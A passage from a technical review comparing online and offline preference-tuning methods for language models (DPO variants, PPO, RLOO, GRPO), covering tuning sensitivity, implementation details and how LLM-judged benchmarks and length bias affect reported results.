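A gain from online training may come partly from the person or model that judges the fresh responses. Guo and colleagues used a language model as the judge. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy writes two responses, the judge picks one, and the policy is updated using the standard DPO loss or a related one. In human evaluations on several tasks, Guo and colleagues found that this method beat both offline methods and RLHF. This shows that DPO with fresh data can compete with reinforcement learning. But the judge's choices also draw on knowledge from its own training, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the fresh responses.

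Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier work overstated the benefit of sampling and overlooked the role of the reward model. Since neither sampling nor a reward model adds information about people's preferences, they suggest that the reward model makes better use of the same labels.

They tested this on HH-RLHF prompts with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A separate golden reward model supplied the preference labels and scored the results. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. The reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. It was also better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

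They then passed the reward model's judgements to DPO without generating any responses. Their method, DP3O, replaces the label of each pair with the target probability

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the reward model's estimate that people would prefer the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha = 1$, the method is standard DPO. If $\hat{p}$ is 0.73 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.865, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.9 between the implicit rewards. Because the target margin is finite, DP3O also reduces DPO's overfitting to pairs with a single label.

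The table gives win rates in per cent for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, against the base model's responses and against the chosen responses in the dataset.

| Method | Against base | Against chosen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 78.6 | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| DP3O | 82.7 | 53.2 | 68.0 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0 | 29.5 | 41.2 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 45.7 | 61.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 |

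DP3O closes about half of the gap between standard and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO, which is generous, because DP3O trails by almost eight points when both are compared with the chosen responses. They accept that fresh sampling probably explains part of the difference.

Two methods that soften every label by a constant amount did worse than standard DPO, so softer labels were not enough by themselves. DP3O also did worse when a DPO policy supplied the probabilities instead of a separate reward model. These results support the claim that the reward model estimates preferences more accurately than the DPO policy. The main limitation is that the true preferences in this experiment followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the reward model also assumed, so its task was easier than it would be with real people's preferences. On AlpacaEval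 2, DP3O's length-adjusted lead over standard DPO was 2.5 points with Mistral-7B and 1.1 with Llama-3-8B.

This explanation only partly conflicts with the one based on sampling. In the shuffled-data experiment by Tang and colleagues, a separate preference model labelled every pair, yet offline IPO still fell behind online IPO, so better labels cannot account for the whole gap. However, those labels recorded only which response won, while DP3O also uses how likely it was to win.

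Tang and colleagues also found that preference models classified 70–90% of their training pairs correctly, while policies peaked at about 70%. But policies that were better at classifying pairs did not write better responses, and the online policies' classification accuracy stayed slightly below 50% on the original dataset. An accurate preference model is useful for training a policy, but training the policy itself to classify pairs does not necessarily improve its responses.

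The benefit of fresh sampling also depends on the reward model's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO's average win rate fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for standard DPO and 39.9% for DP3O. The unreliable reward model kept labelling new pairs, and each round made the policy worse. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO's win rate was 54.4%, above standard DPO's 49.1% but below DP3O's 59.6%.

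*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar problem with a weak model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, its DPO variant scored 55.1 with fresh responses and 61.3 with fixed ones. Fresh responses help only if the judge can evaluate them, and this judge could not reliably distinguish good ones from bad because they differed from the responses it was trained on.

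### Good results from fixed data

Geng and colleagues found that DPO can improve a model using responses that are worse than its own. Their simplest experiment treated answers with more bold section headings as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, while the training answers had only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
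| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model down towards the examples, while DPO learned the difference between the two answers and greatly exaggerated it. This shows that DPO can go beyond its data without new samples, but also that doing so is risky, because the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Online training would have produced such answers during training, and a judge that rated them poorly could have discouraged them.

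The gains in general ability were smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, it fell from 63.9 to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points could be chance, though the drop with reversed pairs makes that less likely.

Geng and colleagues ran their largest test on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Tülu 3's developers had used responses from strong models and labels from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead labeled every Qwen 2.5 3B response as better than its Qwen 2.5 1.5B counterpart, without checking individual pairs. The resulting model matched the original Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. The chosen responses only had to be about as good as the starting model's, and beyond that level the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

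This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that larger differences did not help by themselves. The experiments differ in model size, loss and measure of success, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Distance from the policy may also matter, because a 3-billion-parameter model of similar ability could write responses that are fairly likely under an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the late online policies in Tang and colleagues' experiment had moved far from the SFT model. Whatever the reason, DPO can work without fresh responses or the policy's own responses. But the model was only shown to match another offline DPO model, so online training might still have improved it.

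OffSeeker is a weaker counterexample than its subtitle, *Online Reinforcement Learning Is Not All You Need for Deep Research Agents*, suggests. OffSeeker first trained Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful search records. It then sampled several attempts per task from this SFT model and paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 DPO pairs. The data were fixed, but they were close to on-policy when DPO started.

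The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that had online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
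| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each of the two agents leads on three benchmarks. DPO added one to four points, so most of OffSeeker's performance came from SFT on good examples. The agents were also trained on different data, so comparing them isn't a fair test of the algorithms.

The gain from reinforcement learning can vary a lot, as other scores listed by Zhou and colleagues show. For WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, reinforcement learning added between 7 and 16 points to the SFT model's scores on four benchmarks. For DeepDive-9B, it changed the scores on three benchmarks by −0.6, +0.7 and +3.0. OffSeeker shows that an agent can be competitive without online training, but it does not show that offline DPO could replace online training in a project like WebSailor-v2.

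### What remains of PPO's advantage

Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of online DPO and GRPO is the closest test of the loss itself. In maths, online DPO was 0.6 points ahead on Math500, 0.8 ahead on NuminaMath and 0.7 behind on AMC23. The differences on Math500 and AMC23 are well within the standard errors. The NuminaMath difference is only slightly larger than the combined standard error of about 0.7 (0.5 for each score), so it could still be due to chance. On open-ended instructions, online DPO led by 4 to 8 points on three of the four measures and trailed by 4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

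GRPO learns from every response in a group, while DPO uses only two, so the team also tried a version of DPO that compares every correct response with every incorrect one. Neither this version nor combining it with the GRPO loss changed the maths results substantially. The choice of loss made little difference when the fresh responses and the answer checker were the same.

Unlike PPO, GRPO has no value model, and in this experiment the team updated the policy only on current samples, so clipping had no effect. PPO could therefore have scored higher or lower. The experiment also used a single starting model, and its standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

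Xu and colleagues compared iterative DPO with PPO and got results that varied by task. On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between standard DPO and PPO, but in programming it performed worse than the SFT model. However, iterative DPO used less fresh data than online DPO does, and on APPS some of the chosen responses came from the dataset rather than the model.

For dialogue and general instructions, training DPO on fresh outputs therefore seems to remove most, and perhaps all, of PPO's advantage over standard DPO. The maths results point the same way, though they involve GRPO rather than PPO. In programming, PPO's large lead could still come from its loss function, from fresher data or from a poor DPO set-up. Comparing PPO with fully online DPO on the same problems, with the same tests as the reward, would help to separate these explanations.

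## How much do tuning and implementation details decide the winner?

In programming, tuning alone can decide whether PPO beats DPO. Xu and colleagues started with a basic PPO that trained on batches of 64 responses, then added three changes one at a time. The table gives the reward on HH-RLHF for Llama 2 7B and pass@5 on APPS for Code Llama 34B.

| Training | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
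|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| PPO with advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| The same, with large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| The same, with a moving-average reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

On introductory problems, basic PPO scored 16 points lower than iterative DPO, while the full version scored 10 points higher. If the team had tested only basic PPO, they would have reported that iterative DPO was better on the same model, problems and tests. On HH-RLHF, basic PPO beat iterative DPO, and adding all three changes raised its score by only 0.012.

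Advantage normalisation made the largest difference on introductory problems. It subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the reward. Each program received a reward of either 10 or 0, so the raw advantages could be large and uneven. For example, normalisation turns a batch of advantages of 9, −1, −1 and −1 into about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6.

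Large batches help when few programs pass the tests. If one program in 100 passes, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no passing program, which leaves the policy with no success to learn from. With a batch of 512, the team's default, that chance falls to 0.6%.

For the last change, Xu and colleagues stopped freezing the reference model and instead moved its weights slowly towards the policy's, using an exponential moving average. They reasoned that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. This goes beyond tuning, because PPO no longer optimises the objective it shares with standard DPO. On SafeRLHF, they similarly updated the reference model in iterative DPO, replacing it with the latest policy after each round.

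A different β could also have changed the result for dialogue. PPO's reward on HH-RLHF was 0.718 with β at 0.1 but 0.629 with β at 0.2, which is below iterative DPO's 0.678. Standard DPO was less sensitive to β, with rewards between 0.597 and 0.611 as β varied from 0.05 to 0.2.

### Details hidden in the code

Some choices that affect PPO are in the code, and a paper may never mention them. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 system for summarising Reddit posts and documented 25 such details. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used one learning rate, $3\times10^{-6}$, for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, and did not tune it.

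As in OpenAI's work, larger models did better at each stage of the reproduction. The reward models ranked 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs correctly, from smallest to largest. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Both the 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B model. PPO can therefore work without a learning-rate search, at least on a narrow task and with a carefully checked implementation.

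Several of the details prevent errors that are easy to miss:

- **The end of a response.** Models learn to stop by predicting a special end token. Many programs also use this token as padding, the filler that makes all responses in a batch equally long. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop.
- **The position of the score.** The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end token. In one example, the output was 0.65 there, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Responses without an end token have no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave them −1.
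- **Dropout.** This technique randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It makes the same token's probability vary from one calculation to the next, which distorts both the KL penalty and PPO's probability ratio.
- **The value model's starting point.** Huang and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model, so that its first predictions would already be useful.

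The paper reports a with-and-without comparison in PPO for only one of the 25 details, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch. Whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but the difference in win rate largely disappeared when summaries of similar length were compared. The case for most of the other details rests on OpenAI's code and on reasoning about what would go wrong without them, so it is hard to say which ones matter most.

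Random seeds also mattered. Two of the 1B runs moved very far from the SFT model, with KL distances of around 50 and 85. They scored higher on the training objective than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. In one run, the policy wrote whole sentences without spaces. The settings were the same for every seed, so a team that trained only one 1B model could have reported either a success or a failure. A weak reward model probably contributed, since the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs.

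Huang and colleagues released their code, training logs and 36 trained models, one for each combination of size, seed and training stage, so other researchers can examine the failed runs as well as the successful ones.

They also trained DPO models with the reward models' learning rate, batch size and order of examples, and set β to 0.05. DPO's implicit reward ranked validation pairs less accurately than the separate reward model at every size and with every seed. They describe this comparison as fair, but settings that suit one method may not suit the other. Their learning rate was six times the rate that had become common for DPO, about $5\times10^{-7}$.

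### Does PPO need all its machinery?

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that much of PPO solves a problem that language models rarely have. In robotics and games, a policy often starts out random, so a few noisy updates can ruin it. After SFT, a language model already writes sensible text. In one of their models, the most probable token held about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 tokens together held more than 90%. Updates to such a policy should be less noisy, which reduces the need for a value model and clipping.

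Their experiments support this for two common tasks, Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogue. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it did no harm. They also varied $\lambda$, the setting that controls how much PPO relies on the value model's later predictions. Reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1, which suggests that errors in those predictions hurt training more than the reduction in noise helped.

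They then compared PPO with simpler methods. Vanilla policy gradient removes clipping and the probability ratio from PPO and sets $\lambda$ to 1. REINFORCE also treats the whole response as a single action and uses the average reward so far as its baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each response's reward. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the third has an advantage of 3 − 3 = 0 and the fourth has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4.

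The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4, against the reference summaries for the Reddit posts and the chosen responses in HH-RLHF.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
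| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Every simpler reinforcement learning method beat PPO on all three tests. RLOO with four samples also beat DPO, by 11.3 points on summaries and by 2.2 points with Llama. With about 1,000 test prompts, the 2.2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

With Llama, Ahmadian and colleagues found PPO 30 points behind DPO, whereas Xu and colleagues found it ahead on the same dataset with a similar model. The PPO run by Ahmadian and colleagues probably went wrong. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO, and very short answers are at a disadvantage when GPT-4 picks the more helpful one. PPO also earned less reward than the simpler methods from the same reward model, so its optimisation must have fallen short.

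The learning rate is one possible cause. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three rates for RLOO and two for PPO, and reported no search for DPO. They chose $1\times10^{-6}$, the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. A rate between the two tried for PPO might also have helped.

The two papers' findings are more consistent than their rankings. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which worked best for Ahmadian and colleagues, so their strong PPO already included one of the simplifications. Both also found that PPO's refinements made little difference in dialogue. Xu and colleagues found that advantage normalisation and large batches mattered most in programming, which Ahmadian and colleagues did not test.

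Papers that report results for "PPO" can therefore be describing quite different procedures:

| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Ahmadian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's learning rate | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| β | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 or 0.1 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 | 512 or 2,048 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 4 | 2 |

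### DPO's learning rate and β

DPO has fewer settings than PPO, but they matter just as much. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) credits Zephyr-β's developers with discovering that DPO worked well at "weird low learning rates" of about $5\times10^{-7}$. His late-2023 Interconnects post, *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, discusses an Nvidia experiment in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO. Nvidia had trained DPO at a learning rate of $9\times10^{-6}$, about 18 times the rate that worked well for Zephyr-β. The higher rate could explain why DPO did worse, but only a new run at a lower rate could confirm this.

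In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much learning rate and β matter by training Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with different combinations of the two. For the 4B model, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the better model would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

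In Xu and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiment, PPO won 58% of its comparisons with DPO, excluding ties. Mahadik and colleagues used different models and judges, so the comparison is rough, but a poor choice of settings can apparently worsen DPO's results by far more than PPO's usual lead. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each combination with only one seed, so chance probably exaggerates the gap between the best and worst results.

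Good settings often failed to carry over to other models and data. The combination of settings that worked best for the 1.7B model was the worst of the nine shared combinations for the 4B model. The best combination for the team's main preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, was also the best for UltraFeedback at 0.6B, but it was the worst of the nine at 8B and 14B. Copying DPO's settings from an earlier paper can therefore produce a very weak baseline, even if that paper tuned them carefully.

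Validation loss, a common way to choose settings, predicted benchmark results poorly. On a scale where 0 is the best combination of settings and 1 the worst, the combination with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks. For the 0.6B model, it was the worst combination in the grid on chat quality. A team that chose settings by validation loss could therefore run a large search and still end up with a weak DPO model.

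The best β also varies widely. In the main experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, it was 0.01 for every model size, the lowest value they tried. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) reports that a much higher β worked better on training pairs that the model had judged itself. DPO solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt with the usual β of 0.1, and 13.56% in its best configuration, with β at 5, which was still worse than SFT. The higher β probably helped because the labels were noisy, and a high β limits the damage from wrong ones.

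*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) explains why tuning β alone can mislead. A lower β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 also makes the first step of plain gradient descent ten times smaller. With a fixed learning rate and limited training, the policy may then move less instead of more. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step according to recent gradients, often hide part of this effect, but a search should still vary β and the learning rate together.

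Some tasks are less sensitive to tuning. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that results differed only modestly across learning rates and values of β. The models had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. This task leaves little room for the policy to drift towards other responses, so the result may not apply to open-ended writing.

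Some researchers have tried to reduce the need for tuning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β-DPO, which adjusts β according to the quality of the preference pairs, and ε-DPO, which adjusts it for each example. β-DPO adds its own setting for how it filters out unusual pairs.

The number of epochs also matters, because DPO can keep widening the margin between two responses after the model's answers have stopped improving. Xu and colleagues trained DPO for two epochs on dialogue but only one on code, where performance had already deteriorated. Choosing the DPO checkpoint by validation score, as they did for PPO, would have given some protection against training for too long.

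### The model that DPO starts from

DPO's result also depends on whether the starting model has seen data similar to the preference pairs. In Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF runs on the full set of pairs, doing SFT on safe responses as well as Alpaca raised DPO's share of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%. PPO's share was above 99% either way.

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's improvement to a smaller mismatch between the reference model and the preference data. Part of the improvement may come from SFT alone, since training on safe responses should make a model safer. The Alpaca model gave 41.6% safe responses before DPO. Another table in the paper lists an SFT model at 52.1%, which is probably the version with extra safety training. If so, about 10 points of the 16-point improvement came from a safer starting model, and the gain from DPO itself rose only from about 14 points to 20.

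Iterative DPO, starting with responses from the safety-trained model, improved safety more. The share of safe responses was 86.7% after the first round and 99.7% after the second. But helpfulness scores were lower than the −1.62 from DPO on the original pairs, at −3.22 after the first round and −2.96 after the fourth.

Researchers can easily leave the extra SFT stage out of a comparison because it happens before either method begins. If they start both methods from a model that was never trained on responses like those in the preference data, DPO may do badly for a reason that one more round of SFT could partly fix.

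### What a fair tuning budget would be

A badly tuned baseline can produce a false win for either method. A team that compared well-tuned iterative DPO with basic PPO on APPS would have concluded that DPO was better at programming. Running DPO with one of the worst settings that Mahadik and colleagues found could have made almost any alternative look better.

A method can appear to win because it was given more runs, even when neither method is badly tuned. If two methods are equally good and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three runs will be about 0.85 points higher on average than a single run. That is more than PPO's average lead of 0.7 points in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, who did tune both methods. With six runs against one, the expected lead is about 1.3 points. Repeating the winning set-up with new seeds would expose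 this advantage, because luck does not carry over.

Xu and colleagues put more work into PPO than into DPO. They improved PPO in three ways and measured the effect on the same benchmarks they used for the final comparison. For DPO, they kept the learning rate at $1\times10^{-6}$ and tuned little besides the batch size. PPO's gain of 26 points on introductory problems is much too large to be due to chance. But DPO might also have improved with more work, so the final 10-point gap does not show how far apart the two methods are at their best.

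Equal tuning effort is harder to define. If both methods get the same number of runs, PPO is searched less thoroughly because it has more settings. Giving them the same computing time would allow a far more thorough search for DPO, since one PPO run in the Tülu 3 project used as much machine time as 14 DPO runs. Equal computing time suits a developer with a fixed budget, but a researcher who wants to know what each method can achieve should continue both searches until the scores stop improving. In either case, reporting the best score so far after each run would let readers see whether more tuning could change the ranking.

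Researchers should also choose the best settings for both methods in the same way, such as by scores on a separate set of validation prompts. If the best value is at the edge of the range tested, the search should continue beyond it. Short runs can reduce the compute needed. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO rankings after about 30% of training correlated with the final rankings at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size, so a team can drop many poor settings early.

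*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes its hyperparameter search unusually clearly, so readers can see how much tuning each method received. It tested seven values of β for DPO at one learning rate, then tried the two best values at four other learning rates, for a total of 15 combinations. The same procedure covered 20 combinations for SimPO, a variant of DPO with two main settings of its own. The search could still have missed DPO's best combination, because it discarded five of the seven β values after trying them at only one learning rate.

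## Do the benchmarks behind these claims measure better alignment?

Researchers often compare preference training methods on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In all three, a language model judges the answers, so a higher score means that this judge preferred them. Better answers tend to raise the score, but so do longer and more heavily formatted ones, and the prompts do little to test truthfulness or safety. Many of the reported leads are also small enough to be due to chance.

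### How the three benchmarks produce a score

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval 2 as a set of 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into a public chatbot demo. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also judges the two answers, which it sees in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

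MT-Bench has only 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the usual version, GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it with another model's.

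*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The prompts were selected from 200,000 using GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of qualities such as specificity and complexity. A judge model writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It repeats each comparison with the answers in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgements into a win rate, which a heavy defeat lowers more than a narrow one.

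The swap matters because judges favour answers in certain positions. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%.

The evidence that these judges track human preferences is fairly good. On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Across 38 models, the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. But those 38 models range from weak to excellent, while studies of DPO and PPO usually compare two versions of the same model.

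Li and colleagues tested how well each benchmark separates 20 leading models by calculating the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The share was 87.4% on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% on MT-Bench. A small lead on MT-Bench is therefore very weak evidence, since the benchmark cannot separate most pairs of entirely different models.

### How large a lead has to be

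A win rate from 805 prompts is an estimate, and another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different one. If each verdict is a win or a loss and the true win rate is $p$, the standard error in percentage points is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}.$$

Verdicts between 0 and 1 can only make it smaller. The last column gives the lead one model needs over another for the difference to be significant at the 95% level, if their errors are independent.

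| Win rate | Standard error | 95% margin for one model | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | ±2.1 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 4.9 |

Both models answer the same prompts, so their sampling errors partly cancel. If the verdicts on the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the lead needed at 50% falls from 4.9 points to 3.5.

Published gains are often smaller than that. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) reports that a new DPO variant beat the best competing method by 2.3 points with Llama 3 8B (46.4% against 44.0%) and by 3.3 points with Gemma 2 9B (78.2% against 74.9%). If the length-adjusted win rate has about the same error as an ordinary one, the first gain is not statistically significant even if the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second is significant with that correlation, but not if the errors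 are independent. To confirm a true lead of 2 points near 50%, researchers would need about 4,800 prompts if the errors are independent, or half as many with a correlation of 0.5.

Some gains are too large for the choice of prompts to plausibly explain. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports raw win rates with Llama 3 of 16.8% for DPO and 36.7% for a variant called MixDPO. It also lists the standard errors that AlpacaEval's own software computes, and 14 of the table's 16 match the formula above. MixDPO's is one of the exceptions, at 0.92 where the formula gives 1.70, so error bars are worth checking too.

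### Variation between judgements and training runs

The judge adds noise that these standard errors don't include. *SGDPO* (2025) had GPT judge the same answers several times and found that the scores varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench.

Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty. Suppose that random seeds shift a method's win rate by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per method and independent errors, the lead needed to distinguish two methods with win rates near 50% rises from 4.9 to 6.4 points. Averaging five runs per method reduces it to 5.2 points, but more runs cannot bring it below 4.9 because all runs use the same 805 prompts.

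Recent work has measured variation between seeds, though mostly on other tasks. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models through five sequences of training stages, with three seeds each, and measured their agreement with political views. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. DPO generally reduced this variation, but its effect on a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure. This fits the earlier result for preference vectors, but neither result shows how much helpfulness scores vary between seeds.

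*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to describe a model's internal activations in words. It compared DPO with SFT within each of five seeds, and DPO's average gain was much larger than its variation between seeds. Comparing the two stages within a seed removes the random variation they share. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, also reports means and variances over several seeds. Comparisons of DPO and PPO need to report results over several seeds too, especially for small models, because two of the four 1B PPO runs by Huang and colleagues went badly wrong even though all four used the same settings.

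### Longer answers score higher

Preference training tends to make answers longer, and judges tend to favour long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained Llama 7B on three preference datasets and grouped its answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Any rise in reward within a bin must come from something other than length. The rest of the gain came from a shift towards longer answers.

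They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. As a control, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. To calculate win rates, a panel of simulated annotators compared answers with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
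| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 98% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO fell into the same length bins. With a stronger KL penalty, more of them did, and length accounted for about 85% of the gain.

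PPO with the length reward scored within two points of standard PPO on every dataset, so the learned reward models added almost nothing that this judge could detect. But length alone does not explain the judge's preferences, because on WebGPT and RLCD, PPO with the length reward beat the longest-of-eight control by 8 and 12 points with shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

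DPO has the same tendency. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, where chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. DPO amplified this slight bias, and the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Length explained little of the variation in the implicit reward for responses in the dataset, but it explained 30–46% for the policy's own answers, where the data had no examples to correct the bias.

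Their remedy subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward and then repeats the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual loss with one extra term inside the logistic function:

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_\theta(y_r)] + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference model and $|y|$ is the length in tokens. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and $\alpha$ is 0.01, length contributes 0.5 to the log-odds, so the policy has less to learn from that pair than it would if the chosen response were shorter. At equal average length, this version won up to about 20% more often on HH-RLHF and 15% more often on Reddit summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a different correction and reports better scores with answers 10–40% shorter.

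Since both methods lengthen answers, length bias does not consistently favor either one. PPO's answers were longer than DPO's in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but far shorter in the Llama run by Ahmadian and colleagues.

### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Dubois and colleagues changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by changing only the prompt. It was 22.9% when they asked the model to be concise, 50.0% with the standard prompt, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

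Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

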